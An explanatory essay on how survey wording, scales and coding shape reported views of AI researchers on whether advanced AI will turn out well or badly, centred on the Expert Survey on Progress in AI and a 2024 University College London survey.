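# How question format shapes AI researchers' reported views on how good or bad AI will turn out

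## The surveys and the question they ask

Surveys of artificial intelligence researchers are a common source of figures on how well or badly advanced AI will turn out for humanity. These figures depend both on what the researchers believe and on how the question is written, including whether it calls for a probability or an opinion, which words label the ends of the scale, whether those words come with an example, and how the event is defined. Survey methodologists use the term "framing effect" for a change in answers caused by wording that shouldn't affect them. Many of the widely quoted figures come from one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

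The series covers a lot of ground, from when a machine will be able to fold laundry to how much priority society should give safety research. Its question about the long-run value of advanced AI, the value question for short, depends on a defined term. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the wording. Respondents first have to "assume for the purpose of this question" that HLMI will exist at some point. Then comes the question proper: "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be", with humanity as the party affected and the long run as the period. They answer by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact:

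- "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)"
- "On balance good"
- Roughly neutral
- "On balance bad"
- "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

The opening assumption that HLMI will exist makes every answer conditional. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever come still has to imagine that it has, and their 10% on "extremely bad" means 10% of the futures that contain HLMI. To get the overall risk from HLMI, that figure has to be multiplied by the probability that HLMI ever exists, so someone who thinks that probability is 50% holds an unconditional probability of 5%. AI that falls short of HLMI could also do great harm, but the question doesn't cover it. HLMI is defined by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it, and respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The question also gives no date, so respondents decide for themselves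 what "in the long run" means, which might be 2060 or the year 3000.

### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from only two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 invitation went to a random half of the people who had published there in 2021, and the survey ran from 12 June to 3 August. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) reports 738 participants for that round.

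The 2023 round was much bigger. AI Impacts gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded, meaning that they answered at least one question. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people who weren't, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone. It kept the invitations vague about the subject to limit how much strong feelings about AI risk affected who took part. Most recipients had nine days to respond, from 15 to 24 October.

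The 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey sent to this many people. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%. An ordinary rate can still hide a skewed sample, and the available checks are only partly reassuring. AI Impacts' own results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reports that researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. The opinions of those who took part hardly differed from the group's, with 59.0% giving "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% of all participants. Among participants with twenty or more years in their field, the share was lower, at 48.0%. These checks can only detect differences linked to traits the surveyors can see, such as citations or career length,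 so they would miss researchers who closed the survey because talk of extinction seemed silly.

Another round followed in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed its results as "coming soon", and the journal article published that month covers only 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round appears to be the latest with a detailed published account. Its participants answered in autumn 2023, after the release of GPT-4, so as of December 2026 their answers are old for this field.

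### What the figures mean

Nearly everyone in the 2023 round, 2,704 people, answered the value question. These are the results that AI Impacts published:

| Kind of impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

For "extremely bad", the middle of the 2,704 answers (the median) is 5%, and the average (the mean) is 9%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger numbers. One participant in ten put at least 25% on "extremely bad", and those answers alone contribute at least 2.5 of the 9 percentage points. Large answers raise the mean even more for "extremely good", at the top of the table, which has a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

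The five means add up to 100% because each respondent's answers do, so they can be read as a sort of average forecast, with 52% on the two good categories, 27% on the two bad ones and the rest on neutral. The medians add up to 75%. Each is the middle answer for its own category, so the five together may not match any one respondent's forecast.

A third way to report the answers is to count the people at or above a chosen threshold. In 2023, 57.8% of participants put at least 5% on "extremely bad", 38% put at least 10%, and about 10% put at least 25%. A writer can accurately report from the same data either that most researchers see a real chance of catastrophe or that only about a tenth see a large one. Some published ranges also combine answers to different questions. The often-quoted finding that "between 38% and 51%" of researchers give at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction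 takes its lower end from the value question and the rest from separate questions about extinction itself.

Headlines mostly used the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the coverage in early January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median was 5% on the value question and on two of the three wordings that AI Impacts used to ask about extinction directly. But that figure describes researchers' views poorly, because on the value question 42% of participants gave less than 5% and 38% gave 10% or more, leaving only about a fifth near 5%. "Extremely bad" is also a wider category than extinction, which the label mentions only as an example. Whether that example changes the answers is disputed.

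A single number can't show how widely each researcher spreads probability across outcomes, and sorting researchers into optimists and doomsayers hides most of that spread. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of participants gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of this group still put at least 5% on "extremely bad". Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on "extremely good".

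The choice of statistic matters again when comparing rounds. In 2022, when 559 people answered the value question, the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, and 48% of participants gave it 10% or more. A year later, the mean was 9% and the share was 38%, but the median was 5% in both years. If another two or three in every hundred participants in 2022 had answered 10% instead of something lower, that year's median would have been 10%. Because people tend to give round numbers (every median in the table is a multiple of five), a median can stay the same while opinion shifts considerably, and then jump.

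The fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023 may not reflect a real shift in opinion. Answers to the direct extinction questions barely changed, although only 149 and 162 people answered those in 2022. The wider range of venues does not seem to explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found that NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had very similar opinions to the whole sample. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. Earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones, so the new order may account for some of the fall, but nobody tested this.

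### Newer surveys

Two more recent surveys are from 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which the team at University College London believes is the largest of its kind. They wanted to know whether the public debate, with its few powerful voices and its extreme promises and threats, represented what researchers think. With this aim, which differed from the ESPAI's, they asked about attitudes on a range of issues.

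The other survey reached the news on 7 November. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

We can't tell how much opinion has moved by comparing that result with the 2023 ESPAI, because the surveys differ in several ways. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 675 participants what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed and 38% somewhat or much faster. The rise from 35% to "more than half" looks large, and part of it may well be real after three years of rapid progress. But the 2023 options ended at "much slower", so nobody could choose to stop. They also concerned AI progress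 as a whole, and a person might want to slow only frontier systems. The rate that would make someone feel most optimistic is also not quite the same as the policy they favour, and the two surveys had different samples.

### From question to answer

Survey methodologists, following the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, commonly divide answering a question into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, recalls what seems relevant, forms a judgement, and fits that judgement to the response options. Knowing which step a format choice affects helps in deciding what to do about it. For example, a clearer definition of the event helps respondents who misunderstood it, but not those whose answer wasn't on the scale.

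The published ESPAI results include only one wording of the value question, so we can't use them to directly measure how much its format affected the answers. Other questions in the same survey are more informative about format effects, because AI Impacts gave different versions of them to randomly chosen groups.

Respondents first have to understand the question, and this is where the definition of the event matters most. The labels at the ends of a scale matter here too, since respondents must decide what "extremely bad" means before they can give it a probability. An example from the ESPAI shows how much wording may matter. One group forecast when HLMI would arrive, and another forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance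 by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. From trying out the questions on people, they think some respondents may have taken "occupations" to include physical work in a way that "tasks", the word used to define HLMI, did not, or thought about adoption although the instructions told them not to. The value question can also be misread. Its percentages are meant as chances, but a hurried respondent who expects HLMI to bring both great wealth and great misery could easily use them to describe how much of each to expect.

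An example in a label also affects understanding, by showing how bad "extremely bad" is, and it affects the second step, recall. A person who reads "human extinction" starts thinking of ways it could happen. Recall may also partly explain the roughly seventy-year gap between the two forecasts. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular hard cases could lead anyone to give a later date. The HLMI group did not consider specific occupations first. The survey cannot separate this explanation from a difference in understanding, because the two versions differed in both respects.

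At the third step, the respondent forms a judgement, which is either a probability or a rating of how good things will be, depending on the question. Two well-known tendencies also affect this step. Anchoring is the tendency for a number or example seen beforehand to pull a later estimate towards it. It matters a great deal for small probabilities, where people have little else to base an estimate on. Partition dependence is the tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories offered, which would give each of the five categories in the value question 20%.

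Asking for the same forecast in a different format can change the answer. For the HLMI forecast, half of the respondents received three probabilities and gave a year for each, while the other half received three future years and gave a probability for each. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way, but the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The same pattern appeared in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

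Finally, respondents have to fit their judgement to the form. The number of categories matters again here, as does the way the survey collects small probabilities. A person who believes the chance is one in ten thousand may find it easier to type 0 or 1 than 0.01. Answers must also total 100%, so raising one category means lowering another, a constraint that a stand-alone question lacks. Some of the fitting happens during data cleaning. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues changed an answer of "<20" to a numerical question into 20, the upper limit of what the person could have meant.

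## Choosing between a probability and a value judgement

Someone who asks AI researchers about the future could be after three different quantities: how likely an outcome is, how good or bad it would be if it happened, or the expected value of the future as a whole, which combines the two. To get an expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. With probabilities p and values v, that is

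p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Everyday talk about risk doesn't separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be. A researcher who calls AI "a serious risk" might mean that moderate harm is likely, or that there is a small chance of enormous harm.

The ESPAI's value question collects five probabilities, one for each outcome category. The only value judgements are in the category labels, which rank the outcomes from best to worst. We know that "extremely bad" is worse than "on balance bad", but AI Impacts never asked how much worse. The gap between them could be the same size as the gap between "on balance bad" and neutral, or a thousand times bigger. The 2024 round, whose results are published in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, probably has the same limitation, because the group has kept its questions nearly the same every year, according to its *FAQ* on methods.

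Respondents make some value judgements when they decide which category a possible future belongs in. In one possible future, AI systems run everything and people live long, comfortable lives without any say in what happens. One researcher might call that extremely good and another extremely bad. If both give it a 30% chance, those 30 points go to opposite ends of the scale, and a reader will take one researcher for an optimist and the other for a pessimist, although they expect the same thing to happen. The direct extinction questions have less of this problem because they name an event, but these two researchers could still disagree about whether a comfortable life without any say counts as severe disempowerment.

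### How category weights change who looks optimistic

Take two imaginary researchers, A and B, who answer the value question like this:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 35% | 5% | 0% |

To turn each row into an expected value, we have to pick a weight for every category. The obvious choice is equal steps, from 2 for "extremely good" through 0 for neutral to −2 for "extremely bad". A then scores

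0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.10 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.90

and B scores 0.65, so A looks like the more optimistic of the two. But equal steps imply that human extinction is only twice as bad as an outcome that is merely bad on balance, which is hard to believe. Suppose we change the weight of the worst category to −20 and leave the others alone. A's 5% now costs a full point instead of a tenth of one, and A drops to exactly 0. B put nothing on the worst category and stays at 0.65. Neither researcher has changed their mind about anything, yet B now looks like the optimist.

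A and B tie when the worst category has a weight of −7, which makes it three and a half times as bad as the best category is good. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling all of them would double both scores and leave their order unchanged. A heavy weight on extinction doesn't favour B if flourishing gets an equally heavy weight. With 20 for the best category and −20 for the worst, A leads again, by 7.20 to 2.45. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations might choose weights like these, since they see a lot to gain from flourishing and a lot to lose from extinction.

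Heavy weights also make small probabilities more important. If A had given "extremely bad" 1% instead of 5%, and moved the other four points to neutral, A would score 0.80 even with the weight at −20, again ahead of B. So which of them scores higher can depend on whether A entered a 5 or a 1, and people struggle to tell such small chances apart.

We can score the whole 2023 sample in the same way, using the mean answers that AI Impacts published. Because the score is a weighted sum, scoring the means gives the same result as scoring all 2,704 people separately and averaging, though this doesn't work with medians. With equal steps, the average score is 0.39, slightly better than neutral. With −20 for the worst category, it is −1.23. The average is zero when the worst category's weight is about −6.3. The same answers can therefore support the claim that AI researchers expect advanced AI to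 be good for humanity or the claim that they expect it to be bad, depending on the weight given to the worst category, which AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to choose.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, so their answers are a bit more like B's than A's. Whether that makes them more or less optimistic than men may depend on the weights. The same is true of comparing 2022 with 2023, because the average probability of both extremes fell slightly. The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points. If those points moved to neutral, the fall would raise the weighted score by 0.10 with equal steps and by 1.00 with the heavier weight. With equal steps, the fall at the good end could cancel much of that improvement.

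Most coverage of the survey avoids having to weight the categories by reporting only the worst one, but this leaves out any change in how much good researchers expect. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%.

### The sorted chart and the net optimists

Grace and colleagues had to choose weights for a chart that shows 800 randomly chosen answers from 2023 as vertical bars, one per participant, in order of overall optimism. They sorted the bars by a weighted sum of each person's probabilities, but the caption doesn't give the weights. Someone like A could appear on either side of someone like B, depending on the weights. The point where the chart seems to shift from optimism to pessimism also depends partly on them. None of the percentages in the paper do, and the anonymised data are public, so anyone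 can sort the bars again with different weights.

Grace and colleagues use the label "net optimists" for the 68.3% of participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. This label also depends on a set of weights, though less obviously. Someone is a net optimist if the probabilities they give the two good categories add up to more than those they give the two bad ones. This amounts to weighting both good categories 1 and both bad ones −1, so extinction counts no more than an outcome that is bad on balance. A and B are both net optimists by this test, A by 70% to 15% and B by 60% to 5%.

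Like A, 48.4% of net optimists gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and they make up about a third of all participants. If that category has a weight of −20, a 5% chance of it lowers the expected value by one point, and it takes a 50% chance of an extremely good outcome to offset that. Many people in this group could therefore think that things will probably go well and still, by their own values, see HLMI as a bad bet. Similarly, an operation that will probably succeed can be a bad bet if it carries a small risk of death and would cure only a minor complaint.

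Net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, can also end up with a positive score, because most of them still saw some chance of an extremely good outcome. For example, a researcher who answers 10, 20, 30, 35 and 5%, from best to worst, is a net pessimist by 40% to 30% and scores −0.05 with equal steps. Raising the weight of the best category from 2 to 20 changes the score to 1.75. Not everyone outside the 68.3% is a net pessimist, since some people may give the good and bad outcomes equal totals.

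A survey can also let respondents decide how to weigh the possible outcomes. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 20% were extremely optimistic, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. The 72% who chose an optimistic answer is close to the 68.3% in the ESPAI. This may suggest that people call themselves optimists when they think a good outcome is more likely, without giving extra weight to the size of the possible loss, but the samples and questions differ too much to be sure. An answer of "somewhat optimistic" also doesn't show whether the professor was thinking of the most likely future or of the average over all of them.

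### What a rating of concern measures

Another way to combine likelihood and severity is to ask how worried people should be. In 2023 AI Impacts showed 1,345 participants eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The possible answers were none, a little, substantial and extreme. These scenarios had the largest shares of people choosing "substantial" or "extreme":

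| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | 71% |

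All eleven scenarios had a share above 30%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals ranked in the middle of the list, below bias in areas such as hiring.

As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a scenario may seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and their results give no way to tell which. The ratings therefore don't show that AI researchers think deepfakes are a bigger problem than a catastrophe. Deepfakes were already circulating in 2023, so their probability was close to 100%. Suppose a respondent thinks a catastrophe has a 3% chance and would be a thousand times as bad as the spread of deepfakes. The expected harm from the catastrophe is then thirty times as great. But if the respondent takes "concern" to be about what will probably happen, they could still reasonably call deepfakes an extreme concern and the catastrophe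 a substantial one. Even a respondent who thought in terms of expected harm couldn't show a difference of that size, because there are only four answers to choose from.

Opinion polls about jobs give some indirect evidence that likelihood affects these ratings. The ESPAI described the most severe scenario, in which near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless, and 47% of participants rated it a substantial or extreme concern. Among the US public, 68% told a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll that mass unemployment was an important concern, and 75% told Gallup that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If ratings depended only on severity, the ESPAI scenario should have caused the most concern. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents consider the more extreme scenarios less likely, which might explain part of the difference. But a YouGov survey doesn't fit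 this pattern, since only 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, which sounds milder than mass unemployment. The comparison is also between researchers and the general public, and Gallup asked for a prediction while the others asked about concern.

The concern question may have affected other answers too. About half of the 2023 participants rated these everyday risks before they reached the value question, which was the first in the survey to mention extinction. Thinking about eleven ways AI could do harm might have made them gloomier about its overall impact. It could also have made them less gloomy, if extinction seemed far-fetched compared with the hiring bias and deepfakes they had just read about. Since AI Impacts chose this half at random, comparing their answers to the value question with those of the other participants could test both ideas.

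An easy way to avoid mixing probabilities with value judgements is to ask two questions about each scenario, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The first answer is an ordinary forecast, but the second requires a method for measuring values, and health economists have spent decades trying to find a good one.

### How health economists measure values

Health economists need to know how bad different illnesses are, because they compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. By convention, full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. One way to find the value of an illness such as severe arthritis is a rating scale, on which respondents mark where life with the illness belongs between the worst imaginable health (0) and the best imaginable health (100).

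The number depends on what the bottom of the line stands for. Most people place death above 0 because they can imagine something worse, and researchers rescale the other answers so that death has a value of 0. If someone puts arthritis at 50 and death at 10, the value of arthritis is (50 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 0.44. If they put death at 30, the value is 0.29, even though arthritis is still at 50.

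The standard gamble comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The respondent chooses between living with arthritis for certain and a treatment that gives full health with probability p and otherwise kills them immediately. The interviewer raises or lowers p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If full health is worth 1 and death is worth 0, the gamble's expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so life with arthritis is also worth p to them. Someone who would accept up to a 20% risk of death for a cure is indifferent at p = 0.8, so they value life with arthritis at 0.8.

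The standard gamble usually gives higher values than the rating scale, though a person would give the same number on both if people had precise values and both methods measured them. Since the 1970s, health economists, beginning with George Torrance, have fitted curves to convert ratings into standard gamble values. A common form is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, where r is the rating and published estimates of k run from about 1.6 to 2.3. With these estimates, a condition rated at 0.5 has a standard gamble value between 0.67 and 0.80. This means that people who rate a condition halfway between death and full health would typically refuse a cure with a 50% risk of death and accept a risk of only about 20% to 33%.

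This may be because marking a line requires no sacrifice, and people tend to spread their marks along it, whereas a gamble makes them consider what they would give up. But answers to the gamble also reflect people's feelings about risk. Many people dislike taking any chance with their lives, and they tend to treat a 90% chance of success as if it were lower, so they want better odds before they accept the gamble. This raises the value they give the illness for reasons unrelated to how bad it is to live with.

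Both methods also depend on their reference points. In *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-Scale Valuations* (1997), Han Bleichrodt and Magnus Johannesson found that people's rating of a condition changed with the other conditions they rated. We can test the standard gamble by replacing death with another bad outcome. Suppose a patient values blindness at 0.4, and is indifferent between arthritis and a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of blindness. Arthritis should then have a value of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, and a gamble against death should give the same value. Hilary Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues ran this kind of test in *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine* (1982) and found that the values changed with the outcomes in the gamble.

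### Could either method work for extinction?

A rating scale with extinction at the bottom would be of little use because respondents couldn't use it to express very large differences in value. If extinction is at 0 and today's world is at 100, a respondent who thinks extinction is ten thousand times as bad as a severe recession would have to put the recession at 99.99. Nobody can mark a line that finely, and most people would put the recession at perhaps 90, which would imply that extinction is only ten times as bad. Respondents also like to spread their answers out, so the scale would tend to understate how bad extinction is and make the expected values too optimistic.

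The standard gamble has no such limit. A version for AI could ask respondents to choose between a world much like today's, in which HLMI never exists, and a world with HLMI that has a chance p of great human flourishing and otherwise ends in extinction. If today's world counts as neutral, flourishing is worth G and extinction costs L, a person who is indifferent has pG = (1 − p)L, so L/G = p/(1 − p). That is exactly the information missing from the value question. If "extremely good" keeps its weight of 2, the answers translate into weights for extinction like this:

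| Highest extinction risk the person would accept | Weight for extinction |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 |
| 22% | −7 |
| 9% | −20 |
| 1% | −198 |
| 0.1% | −1,998 |

Equal steps now look very strange, because they imply accepting a gamble with a 50% risk of human extinction. In the example of A and B, someone who would refuse a gamble with more than a 22% risk of extinction should see B's forecast as the better one, if they accept the other weights. For the average answer in 2023, the threshold is 24%. Anyone who would refuse a higher risk than that, which probably includes nearly everybody, should find the average forecast of AI researchers worse than neutral. But this treats the whole "extremely bad" category as extinction. If respondents also used that category for lesser disasters, its average weight should be smaller.

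The method becomes less reliable in the lower rows of the table. The difference between accepting a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk looks small on a questionnaire, but it implies that extinction is about ten times as bad. People's answers in this range can be very unstable. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Estimating the risk of a disaster is different from deciding how much risk to accept, but there is no obvious reason to expect answers about acceptable risk to be much more stable.

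Some respondents would refuse any risk of extinction. In health studies, people refuse any risk of death to cure a mild condition, and the condition then gets a value of 1, the same as full health. Here, a refusal would make extinction infinitely bad compared with flourishing, and any forecast with even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be infinitely bad too. Few people who refuse would accept that. They may think that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. A patient in a standard gamble risks only their own life, but a respondent here would be deciding for eight billion people who had no say. Their answer would then be partly about consent, so it wouldn't measure only how bad they think extinction is.

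Building up to extinction in smaller steps, for example by gambling first on a world war and then on something worse, would make each choice less extreme. But chains like this gave inconsistent values for illnesses, and errors would multiply from step to step. So the standard gamble probably can't give a usable number for how bad extinction is. It might still sort people roughly, although we don't need even that to decide whether A or B is the optimist. A question with options such as 10%, 1%, 0.1% and "no risk at all" would distinguish someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as flourishing is good from someone who thinks it is a thousand times as bad.

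### Whether to ask AI researchers for values at all

The simplest argument against asking AI researchers for value judgements is that they know no more than anyone else about how bad extinction would be. Their knowledge of the technology gives them some advantage in judging what it might do, although Grace and colleagues warn that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They are also unrepresentative of the public, since only about one in ten are women and many have careers that depend on AI progress. If a government wants to know how much risk people should accept in return for a cure for cancer, it seems odd to ask the people who would build the AI. It could take the probabilities from researchers and the values from the public. Anyone can already do this with the publicly available ESPAI data by applying their own weights to the researchers' answers.

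This division of labour doesn't work well, because the probabilities depend on each respondent's judgement of what counts as extremely bad. A reader who applies a weight of −20 to a respondent's 5% probability of an extremely bad outcome needs to know what kind of future the respondent had in mind. One solution is to replace the value labels with descriptions of events. Another is to ask researchers about their values as well, so that we can interpret their answers.

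AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting researchers' guesses even though they are unreliable. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false. The second is that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, including how large the benefits and harms will be, and informed guesses are better than unacknowledged ones. Both reasons best support asking for probabilities, and the second only partly supports asking for value judgements. A researcher might have something useful to say about how many people a disaster would kill, but how much those deaths should count against a cure for cancer is not a factual question.

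A better reason to ask about values is that researchers act on them when they decide which systems to build, choose jobs, and advise governments on whether to slow AI down. Two researchers who want AI to progress at different speeds might disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, in which case more evidence could bring them closer together. They might instead agree that the chance is 5% but disagree about whether that is an acceptable risk for a much better world. More research on AI would do little to settle that disagreement, and we can't tell how common it is from the published answers.

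When a survey aims to forecast what AI will do, it is better to ask for the probability of a clearly described event. A separate question about values is worth adding when the aim is to understand why researchers want different things. We would learn more about net optimists like A by asking even a crude question, such as the largest risk of extinction they would accept for a flourishing future, than by getting more precise probabilities from them.

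## Asking for agreement, a ranking or an open answer

In June and July 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, meaning the risk of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. O'Donovan and colleagues round this to 3% and offer it as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. The 3.4% is a share of respondents, so it isn't comparable to the ESPAI's 5%, which is the median probability that respondents gave to outcomes like extinction.

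### A top worry and a probability

The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave, so we can infer very little about one from the other. Suppose a hundred researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with false information, and all worry more about the false information. The median probability of extinction is then 5%, but nobody names it as their top worry. Now suppose three of the hundred give extinction a 60% chance and name it as their top worry, while the other 97 think it impossible. The share naming it is then 3%, but the median is zero.

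Asking for a single worry also hides whatever comes second. If existential risk were everybody's second-biggest worry, it would score 0%. Having people rank several worries would reveal this, but they would probably need a list to rank. A ranking also doesn't show whether the first worry is slightly bigger than the second or a hundred times bigger.

A researcher who ranks fake news above extinction as a worry may still sincerely believe in a 5% chance of extinction. Worry doesn't have to follow expected harm, as with the ESPAI's concern ratings. A homeowner may accept a small chance of the house burning down and still worry most about the worsening damp, because it is there now and they have to deal with it.

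In the ESPAI, AI Impacts asked participants how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. AI Impacts uses this to argue that people with strong fears about AI don't drive the median. It also means that people who have barely considered the subject will give a probability when asked for one, though they seem unlikely to mention extinction unprompted.

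The two surveys' results are closer when their questions are more alike. False information comes ahead of an AI catastrophe in both the ESPAI's concern ratings and the UCL answers.

### Open and closed questions

An open question lets people answer in their own words, and a closed one offers them a set of answers. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed how much this choice can affect results in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One randomly chosen group got an open question, and fewer than 3% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group saw those four problems on a list but could still name a different one, and 60% chose one of the four.

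Schuman and Scott deliberately picked problems that people rarely mention, so most lists would have a smaller effect. But the experiment shows that a problem can score low on an open question even when people think it is important. They may not have thought of it, or may not have realised it was the kind of answer the interviewer wanted. If the UCL team had offered existential risk on a list of possible top worries, more than 3% might well have chosen it.

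The UCL survey also included a closed question, which asked respondents to tick the ways in which AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the most common choices. Three of them have rough equivalents among the open answers:

| Harm | Ticked on the list | Named as the top worry |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
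| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
| Cybercrime | 59% | at most 2.1% (security and fraud) |

Much of the difference must arise because people could tick several harms but had to name one top worry. Ticking a harm also meant only that they thought it could happen. The table shows that even malicious use, the most common answer to the open question, reached only 10.6%, so existential risk, at 3%, was named about a third as often.

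### How the coding affects the 3%

Researchers have to sort thousands of written answers into categories before they can count them. The UCL team tried software, found it unhelpful and did the work by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and gave each answer up to three. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

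Five of the codes cover worries that a reader might connect with existential risk. Some answers mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or beats people at most tasks.

| Code | Share of answers | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | We make high-stakes decisions with AI that may not serve our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans go extinct |
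| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI is the most interesting worry |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is coming and we aren't ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans lose power as AI systems become more capable |

We can't add these shares, because one answer may have several codes (the shares for all the codes total about 137%). The first two codes together cover at least 4.0% of the answers, if everyone who mentioned existential risk also mentioned alignment or control, and at most 7.4%, if nobody mentioned both. At 7.4%, a combined category would be the fourth most common worry, just ahead of jobs at 7.1%. On its own, existential risk ranks sixteenth.

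O'Donovan and colleagues did combine other codes, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which they describe as a cluster of concern about what happens once AI reaches its users. They don't report a similar total for the five codes in the table. That total couldn't be more than 12%, and the share of people worried about extinction is probably well below that. The person who called AGI the most interesting worry may not be afraid of it, and someone who writes about alignment could be thinking of unfair loan decisions.

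Karanam says that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI, but that these fears are still a small part of the whole. The 12% limit supports her second point.

The codes are harder to compare with the ESPAI's categories. The ESPAI's extinction question includes severe and permanent disempowerment, which has its own code here. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus could be coded under "malicious use", which describes a cause, or "existential risk", which describes how bad the result is. If the researcher mentioned only terrorists, the coder couldn't tell that they had extinction in mind.

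### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues think the ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. They object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and reveals little about how diverse or uncertain their views are. They also say it leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are. They point out that the organisation behind the ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

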